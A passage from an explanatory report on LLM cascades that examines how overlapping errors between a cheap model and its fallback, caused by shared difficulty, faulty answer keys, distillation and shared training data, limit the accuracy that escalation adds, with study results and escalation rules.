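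CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each samples from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if each model always gave the correct option its average probability for correct options and split the rest evenly among the wrong ones. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely.

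For example, suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. They are both right on 72 questions and give the same wrong answer on eight, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 for matching wrong ones, or 0.653. CAPA is therefore (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), about 0.42.

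Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, to exclude pairs that were alike because one descended from the other. CAPA rose clearly with accuracy, so more accurate models gave more similar answers even when they came from different developers.

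This agrees with Kim and colleagues' accuracy estimates, but the two studies aren't fully independent because both took answers from the same HuggingFace leaderboard. Only Kim and colleagues' other two sources provide a separate check. CAPA also counts matching wrong answers as similarity and different wrong answers as disagreement. Its rise could mean that models fail on the same inputs more often, that their wrong answers match more often when they do, or both, but only more shared failures would reduce a cascade's accuracy. The comparison is also between models of similar accuracy, so it doesn't measure how much a weak model's errors overlap with a strong one's.

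### Multiple-choice questions hide joint failures

Most of these figures come from multiple-choice tests, where a model can pick the right answer by chance. If both models in a cascade guess at random on a four-option question, they will both be wrong only 56% of the time. In 19% of cases only the large model will be right, so escalation appears to fix an error. In another 19% only the small model will be right, so escalation appears to introduce one. If a user asked the same question without options, both models would probably get it wrong.

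Chen tested the effect of question format on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In multiple-choice form, the share of questions that every model got wrong was about zero. Chen removed the answer options and gave the same questions to 18 models. A panel of five language models graded each answer against the reference answer by majority vote, and no judge graded its own answers.

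All 18 models failed on the same ten of the 79 questions (12.7%) for which every model produced a gradable answer. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.2% to 22.0%. Among the 11 models tested on both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

The share of questions that every model fails depends on how strictly the panel grades. The models all fail on the same 19 of the 79 questions if every judge must accept an answer, but on only three if one judge's approval is enough. The 79 questions are easier than the full set of 130, because the hardest ones often lacked an answer from at least one model and were left out. Including them would probably raise the share.

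Since the questions stayed the same, the subject matter can't explain the change. The size of the jump is less certain, because Chen's main multiple-choice analysis covered 52 models, and a larger group is less likely to all miss a question when guessing. If 18 models guessed at random on a four-option question, they would all be wrong about 0.6% of the time, while 52 models almost never would. Chen matched the pools of models for the accuracy figures but doesn't report a matched comparison for questions that every model got wrong.

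If an operator's users type free-form questions, a multiple-choice benchmark will probably overstate how often the large model can correct the small model's errors.

### Questions that are hard for any model

Even unrelated models will fail on the same questions if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a benchmark has 700 easy questions and 300 hard ones. Two unrelated models each err on 5% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, and within each group their errors are independent. Each model makes 200 errors. If their errors were independent across the whole benchmark, they would share about 40, but here they would share about 92, nearly all on hard questions. Their error correlation would be 0.33, not far below the 0.38 that Chen found on MMLU-Pro for models from different developers.

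Correcting for accuracy doesn't remove this effect. CAPA calculates chance agreement as if a given model were equally likely to get any question wrong, so the two unrelated models in the example would still score above zero if their shared errors raised their agreement above that level.

Models from different developers can all fail on the same inputs. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers and found 17 that no model solved. A common parent model or a single company's training methods can't explain failures shared by models from so many developers.

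Difficulty explains less about why models give the same wrong answer. If models guessed when they didn't know the answer, their wrong answers would match at the chance rate, which is a third on Helm. The observed rate is 60%, so something must be leading models to the same wrong option. It could be a misconception they have all learned, or a wrong option that looks plausible to anyone who half understands the question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that more accurate models may tend to choose those.

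Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain why stronger models make more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty isn't a major reason for the trend. That result applies to the increase from weak to strong models and doesn't show how much of the overlap present at every level comes from difficulty.

Testing how much difficulty contributes to shared errors would require a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. If researchers call a question hard because many models get it wrong, difficulty explains the overlap only by definition. The error rate among human experts would be one independent measure.

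### Wrong answer keys

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make two models appear to fail on the same questions when both answered correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 20 of them. Two good models answer all 20 correctly, and the grader marks both wrong. On the other 980 questions, each model makes 30 real errors, unrelated to the other's. Each model's measured error rate is then 5%, and the two share about 21 measured errors, while independent errors at that rate would produce an average of 2.5 shared errors. The measured error correlation is 0.39, even though the models' real errors are independent.

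The two models also give the same answer on all 20 of those questions, so the faulty key raises the matching rate as well. As models improve, they make fewer real errors but the key's errors stay the same, so a growing share of their recorded errors comes from the key. Faulty keys could therefore contribute to the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues report checking the leaderboards' keys, so the size of any effect is unknown.

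The résumé task has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues calculate each model's error by subtracting the same human rating from its score. If the human rated a candidate too low, both models appear to overrate that candidate, and the correlation between their errors rises. Kim and colleagues note that such ratings are subjective, so some of the 0.653 correlation probably reflects the human rater.

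To guard against grading errors in a test on competitive programming, Chen kept only the 63 of 140 problems for which the grading software accepted a known correct solution. Most of the others lacked a short reference solution in Python. The software also allowed three times the official time limit so that correct programs wouldn't fail for being slow. All 18 models still failed on five of the 63 problems (7.9%), and a grader that rejects every solution can't explain those failures.

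Software that extracts answers from a model's text can cause the same problems as a faulty answer key. An early version of Chen's grader misread long-winded responses, and correcting it changed one model's accuracy by 26 points and the average model's by five. Such a fault creates false joint errors when both models in a pair are long-winded, and false rescues when only the small model is.

### Shared training data, architecture and parent models

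Developers draw on much of the same public text, so models from different companies can learn the same mistake. For example, two models could separately learn the common claim that Venus is the nearest planet to Earth. Shared text is a plausible explanation for matching wrong answers across companies, but the evidence is indirect because none of the surveys above varied the training data. A direct test would be to train pairs of models from scratch, some pairs on the same text and others on different text, and compare how much their errors overlap at equal accuracy.

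The evidence on architecture is mixed. On HuggingFace, a shared architecture is associated with a matching rate 7.6 points higher. But many models on that leaderboard are fine-tuned, meaning that someone took a released model and trained it further. Two fine-tuned versions of the same model start from the same learned weights and share the same original training data. Kim and colleagues included up to five models from each person who fine-tuned other people's models, so their estimate combines the effects of architecture, starting weights and training data.

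Goel and colleagues studied models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design most language models use. Their preliminary analysis suggests that changing the design may not be enough to make models' errors differ. If so, shared parent models and data would account for more of the 7.6 points than the design does.

In some cases there is strong evidence that models share errors because they share a parent. For example, two Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the inputs they both got wrong. It is harder to say how much a shared parent contributes in general, because fine-tuning can change some answers and leave others alone, and labels of shared ancestry don't record how much further training each model has had.

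Later training may also make models more alike. Goel and colleagues found a steeper rise in similarity among models trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with companies using similar methods and examples at this stage, but it doesn't prove that they are the cause. They point out that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody has yet worked out.

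### Do distilled models repeat their teachers' errors?

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so when the teacher is wrong, the student learns from a wrong answer. Unlike the other proposed causes of shared errors, this one is easy to test, because researchers can train the same student with and without a teacher and compare the results.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares the mistakes of teacher and student models in particle physics. The models classify jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions, accepting the kind that physicists are looking for and rejecting the background. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. When one teacher wrongly accepted a background jet and another rejected it, a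 student was more likely to accept the jet if its own teacher had. The shared errors therefore depend on the particular teacher and not only on how difficult the jet is.

The same students made far fewer mistakes on background jets that the teacher correctly rejected. Distillation made them more likely to share their teachers' right answers as well as their wrong ones. These classifiers are much simpler than language models, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be in a language-model cascade.

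With language models, the training method affects which errors the student picks up. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted an error in a teacher by training it to cut some lists short after the seventh item, which it then did in 2.25% of samples. The students wrote their own text during training, and the training moved their word probabilities towards the teacher's. The paper compared two ways of measuring the distance between the student's and teacher's probabilities.

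Forward KL divergence heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to outputs the teacher produces, so the student has to learn even the teacher's rare behaviours. Students trained this way cut the list short in 99 of 6,400 samples, about two thirds of the teacher's rate. Reverse KL divergence mainly penalises a student for producing outputs the teacher wouldn't, so the student can ignore a rare behaviour with little penalty. Students trained with it never cut the list short in 6,400 samples.

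The amount of training mattered too. When the teacher made the error 48% of the time, a student trained with forward KL made it in 76% of samples after 28 steps and in 25% after 42 steps. A planted formatting habit may also spread differently from a false belief, which a student might have learned from its own training data anyway.

Ordinary distillation can make an error more common than it was in the original data. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) reports that its distilled models often produced Danish when asked for Kalaallisut, the language of Greenland, and Hindi when asked for Sanskrit. These errors were more frequent in the teacher's translations, on which the students were trained, than in the original models' training text. The paper suggests two possible explanations, a feedback loop from training on a model's own output and a difference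 in subject matter between the two datasets. The researchers filtered out the bad translations and distilled the models again.

Models trained on another model's labels don't copy all of its mistakes, and some become more accurate than the model that taught them. Goel and colleagues trained larger models (the students) on labels from smaller ones (the teachers), the reverse of the usual direction. Across 15 language tasks, the students started at an average accuracy of 75.1%. The teachers, which had been trained specially for each task, were 4.1 points more accurate than that, and the students finished 7.4 points above their starting level. They also trained a version of each student on the true answers. On questions that this version got right and the teacher got wrong, the students trained on the teacher's labels were right 71.9% of the time.

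The students improved most on tasks where their errors had differed most from the teacher's, even after allowing for the gap in accuracy. Escalation is useful because of the same differences. When a small model learns from the large model it escalates to, it starts to get right some of the inputs that the large model would have corrected.

### How distillation changes what escalation adds

*EchoDistill* (2026) reports accuracy separately for questions the teacher got right and wrong, which is the breakdown a cascade operator needs. Its models answer questions about audio. The teacher receives a clean recording, while the student learns to answer from a noisy one. The table compares the distilled student with a model trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method.

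| Teacher's answer | Distilled student's accuracy | Comparison model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with high confidence | 84.76% | 81.80% |
| Right, with low confidence | 71.01% | 67.65% |
| Wrong | 42.11% | 43.30% |
| All questions | 62.99% | 61.54% |

If the teacher were the fallback in a cascade, the first two rows would mean fewer rescues, because the student already gets more of those questions right. The third row would mean slightly more joint errors and fewer harms. When the teacher was wrong, the student gave the same wrong answer 34.15% of the time. The 1.2-point drop in the third row is small, and the researchers present these figures as a description, not as proof that distillation caused the difference. The teacher is also no larger than the student, so a real cascade could show a different balance.

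An extension of the earlier worked example, with invented numbers, separates the benefit of a better cheap model from the harm of shared errors. In every case, the fallback gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the cascade escalates the same shares of the cheap model's errors and right answers as in the earlier example. The original cheap model gets 700 right and shares 80 errors with the fallback. Distilling it from the fallback raises its correct answers to 780 but also raises the shared errors to 90. The last column shows a cheap model that also gets 780 right but learned without the fallback and shares only 80 errors with it.

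| | Original cheap model | Distilled from the fallback | Improved without the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model's accuracy | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| Joint errors | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Rescues | 220 | 130 | 140 |
| Harms | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy of a perfect choice | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Escalated questions | 400 | 354 | 354 |
| Cascade accuracy | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| Gain from escalation | 17.1 points | 10.2 points | 10.7 points |

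After distillation, escalation adds 10.2 points instead of 17.1. Most of that decline would occur with any equally large improvement in the small model's accuracy, because a more accurate small model leaves fewer errors to correct. The ten additional inputs that both models get wrong account for only half a point of the decline.

The distilled cascade makes about 3.5 calls to the fallback for each extra right answer, up from 2.3 in the original. But it is more accurate than the original and makes 46 fewer calls per 1,000 questions, so an operator who compared the two only by the gain from escalation would choose the worse one.

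## What happened when cascades with overlapping errors were tested?

Few researchers have measured how much two models' errors overlap and then run a cascade on the same items. Rao and Callison-Burch did both in their study of models that grade text against a rubric. Their cascades cut the cost of grading on most sets of items but rarely beat the best single model. Another group paired one of the same cheap models with a much stronger fallback and reported a better result, but against an easier baseline.

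### Two cheap classifiers and three language-model judges

Each item in the rubric study is one criterion applied to one piece of text, such as the grammar of a student's essay on a scale of one to five. The study has 5,003 items in nine sets, taken from seven public benchmarks with human judgments. Two sets use yes-or-no questions. The other seven mostly use ordered levels, and a judge is right only if it picks the same level as the human label.

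The cheap models are TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Both are classifiers that read plain-language instructions and return a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any text. The fallbacks are three lower-priced language models that reason before they answer: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Grading all nine sets with these models cost 29 to 325 times as much as with Jev. Rao and Callison-Burch expected such different designs to produce different errors, which would favour a cascade.

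They had every judge grade every item and then replayed the cascades from the recorded answers. For any threshold, they could look up the answer the cascade would have returned, as well as the fallback's answers on items that would not have been escalated. They repeated the comparison under three other conditions: with the language models reading a whole rubric at once, with more reasoning, and with a more expensive model from each of the same three developers.

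### The language models repeated the classifiers' confident errors

Two strict graders will often give an essay the same low mark even if nothing about that essay misled them both. The study's independence baseline accounts for this. Suppose Jev rates an essay's grammar at level 1 and the human label is level 2. The baseline is how often Gemini gives level 1 to other essays whose grammar label is also 2. If Gemini repeats Jev's errors more often than the baseline predicts, that suggests something about those essays misled both judges.

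Rao and Callison-Burch took each classifier's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with ordered levels. That gave 84 errors per classifier and 252 language-model answers to compare with them.

| Classifier | Lower-priced judges: errors repeated | Expected if independent | Costlier judges: errors repeated | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% | 94.8% | 52.0% |
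| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% | 79.8% | 47.8% |

Using a better, more expensive model from the same developer barely changed the result for Jev. The overlap was weaker when the comparison included Jev's less confident errors. The lower-priced judges repeated 57% to 68% of all its errors on each set, compared with a baseline of 27% to 54%.

A cascade keeps the cheap model's most confident answers, so it would keep most of these shared errors. They don't make it less accurate than the fallback alone, which would have made the same mistakes at a higher price. But the cascades had few chances to be more accurate than their fallbacks. In the best Jev cascade for each of the seven sets, Jev was right and the fallback wrong on at most 14 kept items.

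The Decider's errors on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, show that a low repetition rate doesn't guarantee a useful fallback. The three language models gave 36 answers on the Decider's 12 confident errors. Only 16 repeated the Decider's answer, slightly fewer than the 19.5 expected, but all 36 were wrong because the other 20 marked the essay even lower.

### Gains with thresholds chosen on test items and on held-out halves

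A researcher with a graded test set can try every threshold and report the best, but an operator has to choose one before seeing the inputs. Rao and Callison-Burch call the researcher's choice an oracle threshold. It overstates the cascade's gain because part of that gain comes from fitting the quirks of the test set.

Their stricter method split each set at random into two halves. They used one half to choose the threshold, the fallback and the best single judge, and scored those choices on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

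The table shows gains in percentage points over the best single judge, which could be any of the three language models or the classifier. The cost columns show the cost of a cascade tuned to match the best language-model judge, as a share of that judge's cost.

| Items graded | Jev: gain, threshold from test items | Jev: gain, held-out halves | Jev: cost | Decider: gain, threshold from test items | Decider: cost |
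|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | −0.4 | −1.0 | 6.6% | +0.7 | 5.3% |
| Health chatbot replies (HealthBench) | +2.0 | +1.5 | 15.6% | 0.0 | 97.3% |
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.0 | −0.1 | 99.8% | −3.7 | 0.3% |
| Dialogue turns (FED-Turn) | −5.2 | −7.3 | 45.5% | +0.2 | 66.3% |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 0.0 | −0.9 | 77.9% | 0.0 | 81.8% |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | +0.6 | −0.9 | 35.6% | +0.9 | 0.4% |
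| Long answers (LFQA) | +0.6 | +0.6 | 39.0% | +1.7 | 17.9% |
| Topical chat replies (USR-TC) | +0.3 | −0.7 | 47.5% | −3.9 | 28.1% |
| Replies in persona (USR-PC) | +1.3 | +0.8 | 31.3% | +1.0 | 27.4% |

Jev's largest gain, on the health replies, was about eight more correct answers out of 406, which wasn't statistically significant. On held-out halves, its cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets.

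Results differed little in the other conditions. With lower-priced fallbacks, the largest gain in any condition was 2.7 points, when the language models did more reasoning and the threshold was set using the test items. On held-out halves it was 2.5 points. With costlier fallbacks, one Jev cascade gained 3.7 points on HelpSteer2, but the costlier judges it was compared with did poorly on that set. When the lower-priced judges also counted as candidates for the best single judge, no cascade with a costlier fallback gained more than 1.7 points.

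The large deficit on FED-Turn has little to do with shared errors. Jev can answer a rubric question in more than one format. The cascade used a format that was right on 61.5% of these items, with Gemini, which was right on 65.2%, as the fallback. With the best threshold, the cascade reached 65.5%, slightly above both of its members but well below the 70.7% that Jev reached in a format the cascade didn't use.

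The savings were more consistent. A cascade tuned to match the best language-model judge cost less than half as much as the judge on seven sets with Jev and on six with the Decider. When the language models read a whole rubric in one request, which made them cheaper too, this was true on only four sets for each classifier. On new items, the cascades matched the judge only approximately. On six of the sets, Jev cascades with the best language model as fallback cost 16% to 48% as much as that judge and scored 0.2 to 1.8 points lower.

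### Shared errors explain only part of the shortfall

On the essays, Jev and the three language models were all wrong on 64.0% of items, so no escalation rule could have corrected those errors. A perfect choice among the four for each item would have reached only 36.0% accuracy, about six points above Gemini, the best of them.

On the other six sets with ordered levels, all four judges were wrong on the same 17.2% to 31.5% of items. These figures suggest that picking a correct judge whenever there was one would have raised accuracy roughly 10 to 17 points above that of each set's most accurate judge. A cascade chooses between only two judges, so its possible gain was smaller, but the results still leave some of the shortfall unexplained.

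The confidence score accounts for some of the rest. Jev's AUROC for predicting its own correctness ranged from 0.57 to 0.70 on those six sets. On the essays it was 0.49, no better than chance, so the best Jev cascade escalated 99.9% of them. That cascade matched Gemini's accuracy and cost slightly more than using Gemini alone.

### The Decider was often the best judge already

Another obstacle for the Decider's cascades was that the Decider itself, in one of its answer formats, was the best single judge on six of the nine sets, so escalation meant consulting a weaker judge.

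The essays are the clearest example. In the format used for the cascade, the Decider matched the human label on 47.1% of essay items. Gemini matched it on 29.8%. Gemini was right on 52.8% of the items the Decider got right and 9.4% of the items the Decider got wrong. These rates give the four outcomes shown here per 100 essay items.

| Outcome | Items per 100 |
|---|---|
| Both right | 25 |
| Rescue (only Gemini right) | 5 |
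| Harm (only the Decider right) | 22 |
| Joint error | 48 |

Sending every item to Gemini would correct five answers and turn 22 correct answers into wrong ones. A good confidence score could have picked out some of the five, but the Decider's had an AUROC of 0.52 on this set, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The errors overlap, since both models were wrong on 48 items, compared with about 37 if their errors were unrelated. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have reached only about 52% accuracy, and the Decider scored 51.0% by itself in another answer format.

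The cascade's measured benefit depends heavily on the baseline. The best Decider cascade for the essays was 17.4 points more accurate than its fallback, but nearly all of that lead came from the Decider's own answers. The cascade was 3.7 points less accurate than the Decider used alone in its better format.

### Disputed labels, small samples and undisclosed training data

Some of the shared errors may be correct ratings that the human labels marked wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a ChatGPT answer claiming that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. The human label was "entirely accurate", but Jev and all three language models rated the answer only partially accurate. The language models pointed out the same mistake: the diodes light a liquid-crystal screen rather than creating the image themselves.

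The human raters often disagreed about the items in the sample of confident errors. Several people had rated the item in 72 of Jev's 84 errors, and they agreed on only ten of those 72. On the essays, 46.8% of the labels are averages that fell halfway between two levels and that the study rounded up. On HelpSteer2, always giving each criterion's most common level scored 60.0%, higher than Jev or any of the lower-priced language models.

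Faulty labels can't explain all of the shared errors. HealthBench has ratings from physicians, who were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident Jev errors the study sampled there. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 cases, compared with an expected ten.

The samples are small. FED-Dialogue has only 25 dialogues, so each half used to choose a threshold contained about 12. Two classifiers are also too few to show how such models behave in general. The study didn't test the developers' most capable models as fallbacks, and it replayed recorded answers instead of running a live cascade.

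The causes of the overlap are still unknown because TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data, and the language models' developers haven't disclosed theirs. Perplexity has described the Decider's training data, which includes some examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the fallbacks. Those labels are one possible source of shared errors. The data also includes HelpSteer2's own labels, which may explain why the Decider did better than the language models on that set.

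### The same cheap model with a stronger fallback

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paired Jev with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive judge they tested. For most of their items, the judge decides which of two responses is better or whether a given text supports an answer. They fixed the threshold using 96 pairs of responses and tested the cascade on 1,610 others. The cascade scored 93.4% at 41% of the cost of GPT-6 alone, which scored 92.5%.

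The cascade's lost gain can also be calculated from their data. In a separate analysis of 4,850 items, they applied a threshold of 0.9 to Jev's confidence. The error rates below are calculated from their reported accuracies.

| | 3,744 kept items | 1,106 escalated items | All 4,850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's error rate | 5.3% | 32.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6's error rate | 5.6% | 25.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-6 erred on 25.0% of the escalated items, compared with 10.0% of all items. Because the cascade escalated 22.8% of items, this higher error rate reduced its gain by 0.228 × (25.0 − 10.0), or 3.4 points. By the same method, concentrating escalation on Jev's errors added 4.7 points. Shared difficulty therefore cancelled roughly 70% of the benefit of a good confidence score, and the cascade beat random escalation by only about 1.3 points.

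Wrong labels inflate that loss. A member of the team checked a sample of disputed items without seeing the labels or the judges' answers. In HaluEval, the benchmark that supplied 3,000 of the 4,850 items, this check covered 26 items that both judges had apparently got wrong. For 24 of them, the evidence didn't support the label.

Not escalating items produced savings but did not improve accuracy. Jev gave its answer the maximum confidence on 2,332 items, and on all but two of these, Jev and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong. The confident errors reported by Rao and Callison-Burch show the same pattern.

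Shared errors did less harm in this study because the fallback model, GPT-6, was so accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult comparisons in subjects such as mathematics and coding, Jev made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24. They shared 15 errors, about three times the number expected if their errors were unrelated. GPT-6 was right on the other 60 comparisons that Jev got wrong. On the 270 pairs held out for testing, the cascade raised accuracy from 81.3% to 92.2%. GPT-6 alone reached 93.0%, but the cascade cost two thirds as much.

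The headline gain of 0.9 points would probably disappear under the baseline that Rao and Callison-Burch used. Most of the held-out pairs come from RewardBench, a set of comparisons between chatbot responses. On all 1,500 RewardBench pairs in the study, the cascade with the 0.9 threshold scored 93.8% and GPT-6 scored 92.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 94.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate judge on the pooled 4,850 items, at 91.1%. With that model as the fallback, the cascade reached 91.2%, so escalation again cost less than using the best judge alone but was barely more accurate.

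Li and colleagues also ran a live test, which the rubric study lacks. They used 570 pairs from two new sources and chose each source's threshold using 100 labelled pairs from that source. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% exactly. These pairs were harder for Jev, so the cascade escalated 74% of them and saved only a quarter of the cost.

### A large gain over random escalation

Chen reports a cascade that appears far more successful. It escalated from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model with 74.8% accuracy, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had 92.1%. On held-out data, the cascade beat random escalation by 11.4 points.

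That figure measures how well the cascade chose which questions to escalate, not whether it was better than using Opus for everything. The small model scores 17.3 points below Opus, so random escalation can also score far below Opus. At a 30% escalation rate, random escalation would score 80.0%, and adding 11.4 points would give 91.4%, still below Opus alone. The cascade would overtake Opus only if it escalated more than about 34% of questions.

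The difference narrows a little when a rubric result is also measured against random escalation. On the health replies, Jev scored 77.3% in the format used for the cascade and Gemini scored 79.6%. The best cascade escalated 33.5% of items and scored 81.5%, a gain of 2.0 points over the best judge. Random escalation at that rate would have scored about 78.1%, so the cascade's gain over random escalation is 3.4 points.

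Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the models. Opus is 17.3 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-nano, so it must correct GPT-5-nano's answers on at least 17.3% of the questions. Gemini's lead over Jev requires it to correct only 2.3% of the health replies. When the cheap model is weak and the fallback is strong, the fallback can correct many errors, even if the cheap model also makes most of the fallback's errors.

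Beating Opus by a similar amount would be much harder for any cascade. On Chen's mix of easy benchmarks, Opus 4.8 was the best of 15 models at 92.3%. Choosing perfectly among the 15 for every question would have reached 96.7%, 4.4 points higher.

### Cascades that detect hallucinations

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes cascades built entirely from cheap classifiers, including Jev and the Decider. The classifiers had to decide whether a text contains a given type of error, such as a false fact or a contradiction. The cascades reversed the usual order by putting the most accurate classifier first and sending the items it was least confident about to weaker ones.

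The tests measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on texts with the error and on texts without it. The held-out column gives results for escalation rates chosen on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth.

| Type of error | Gain over best member, rates from test items | Gain, held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Invented or unverifiable facts | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |
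| Conflict with the supplied source | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Internal contradictions | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Failure to follow instructions | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |

Only the first three gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. These gains are modest, but they are measured against the best member of the cascade, and they held up better on unseen data than Jev's gains did in the rubric study.

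The paper reports how far the judges' errors overlap, mostly between the Decider and GPT-6 Sol, a larger language model that wasn't part of any cascade. It divides the number of items both judges get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong. The Decider's overlap with GPT-6 Sol was lowest for conflicts with a source, at 0.13, and highest for internal contradictions, at 0.50. Its overlap with the other classifiers, which include the cascade's own members, was also highest for contradictions, between 0.51 and 0.57. Contradictions were also the category where escalation added nothing.

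Shared errors would produce this pattern, but five types of error are too few to establish it. Overlap also rises when judges make more mistakes. Two unrelated judges that each err on 10% of items have an overlap of about 0.05, while two that each err on 30% have an overlap of 0.18. This effect accounts for part of the increase but is too small to produce an overlap of 0.50 by itself.

Confidence scores were also less reliable for contradictions and instruction-following, so the cascades may have escalated the wrong items. Liu and colleagues chose the cascades' models and their order using all the data, including the items held out to test the escalation rates. The gains measured on those items may therefore still be slightly too high.

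## Can a better escalation rule avoid inputs that both models get wrong?

Most of the cascades described so far escalate an input when the small model's confidence is low, whether or not the large model is likely to do better. A rule that also predicted the large model's success could avoid escalating inputs that both models get wrong and use those calls for other inputs. Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the ideal version of such a rule in 2023, and several groups have since tried to learn approximations of it from data.

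### The optimal rule

For an input x, let p_S(x) be the chance that the cheap model's answer is right and p_L(x) the chance that the fallback's answer is right. The optimal rule escalates the input when

p_L(x) − p_S(x) > c

Here c is the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify the cost of a call to the fallback. If an operator would pay 300 units to avoid a mistake and a call costs 10, c is 10/300, or 3.3 percentage points. An operator with a fixed budget instead raises c until the escalation rate fits the budget.

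Escalating x reduces the expected number of errors by p_L(x) − p_S(x) and adds a cost of c, so it is worthwhile only when the reduction is larger than the cost. The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the two, so mistakes on borderline inputs hardly matter.

Suppose the small model has a 20% chance of answering a hard question correctly and the large model has a 22% chance. On a medium question, the chances are 60% and 90%. Escalation would therefore gain 2 points on the hard question and 30 on the medium one. With c at 3.3 points, the optimal rule leaves the hard question with the small model and escalates the medium one. A rule based on the small model's confidence would escalate the hard question first.

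Escalating by confidence alone works as well as the optimal rule if both rank the inputs in the same order. This happens when the large model is equally reliable on every input, because its advantage is then largest where the small model is weakest. It can also happen when both models are less accurate on the same inputs. If the large model had a 70% chance of answering the hard question correctly, its advantage there would be 50 points, compared with 30 on the medium question, and escalating the hard question first would be correct. Shared difficulty makes a confidence-based rule escalate the wrong inputs only when the large model's accuracy falls so steeply that its advantage shrinks on the hardest inputs.

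### When the cheap model's confidence is a poor guide

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which confidence should fail, using image classifiers.

A better escalation rule can help when the fallback is a specialist. In one experiment, the small model was trained on every category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fallback was trained on all the dog pictures but only a small share of the others, as little as 2%. The confidence rule sent the fallback difficult pictures of every kind, including many that the small model handled better. A rule that compared the two models' confidence was much more accurate because it escalated mainly dogs. That rule is useless in a real cascade because it has to run the fallback on every picture, but it shows how much more accurate the cascade could have been. When the fallback was trained on everything, the comparison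 added little.

Noisy labels cause a different failure. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small images. The small model was unsure about images from those classes, so the confidence rule escalated them to the large model, although neither model could do better than chance on them. The disputed human labels in Rao and Callison-Burch's study of rubric judges could similarly lead to wasted calls to the large model.

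The third situation is a shift between the training data and later inputs. The models were trained on 500 pictures of each common class and 50 of each rare one, then tested on equal numbers of every class. The larger model did better on the rare classes. The small model's confidence reflected the training mix and poorly predicted where the larger model would help.

Of these cases, noisy labels come closest to inputs that both models get wrong, because the small model is least confident on the inputs where the large model is no more accurate.

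### Learning the rule from graded pairs

Nobody knows p_S(x) and p_L(x) for a new input, but an operator can estimate the difference from past examples.

1. Run both models on a set of inputs with known answers.
2. Record +1 for each rescue, −1 for each harm and 0 when both models are right or both are wrong.
3. Train a small predictor to estimate this number from what is available after the cheap model has answered.
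4. In use, escalate an input when the predictor's output exceeds a threshold.

A predictor trained with squared error estimates the average of the recorded numbers among similar inputs. That average is the chance of a rescue minus the chance of a harm. It also equals p_L(x) − p_S(x), because cases in which both models are right add equally to p_L(x) and p_S(x) and cancel out, while joint errors add to neither. The operator has to run the fallback on every training example, but afterwards only on escalated inputs.

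In Jitkrittum and colleagues' experiments, this method beat confidence-based escalation in all three difficult situations. Their predictor was a small neural network that received the probabilities the pipeline's small model gave to every class. Those probabilities roughly indicate what is in the picture, so the network could learn that dogs are worth escalating and other animals aren't. A predictor that receives only the confidence score can learn not to escalate inputs with the lowest scores, but it can't distinguish two inputs with the same score.

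The method doesn't help when the fallback's errors can't be predicted from the small model's output. The predictor can then do no better than assume a constant error rate, and the rule reduces to ordinary confidence. The learned rule can also overfit. When the specialist had seen 8% of the non-dog pictures, its advantage became harder to predict, and the rule did well on its training examples but poorly on new ones, even though the rule's network had only two hidden layers, with 64 and 16 units.

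### Three possible training targets

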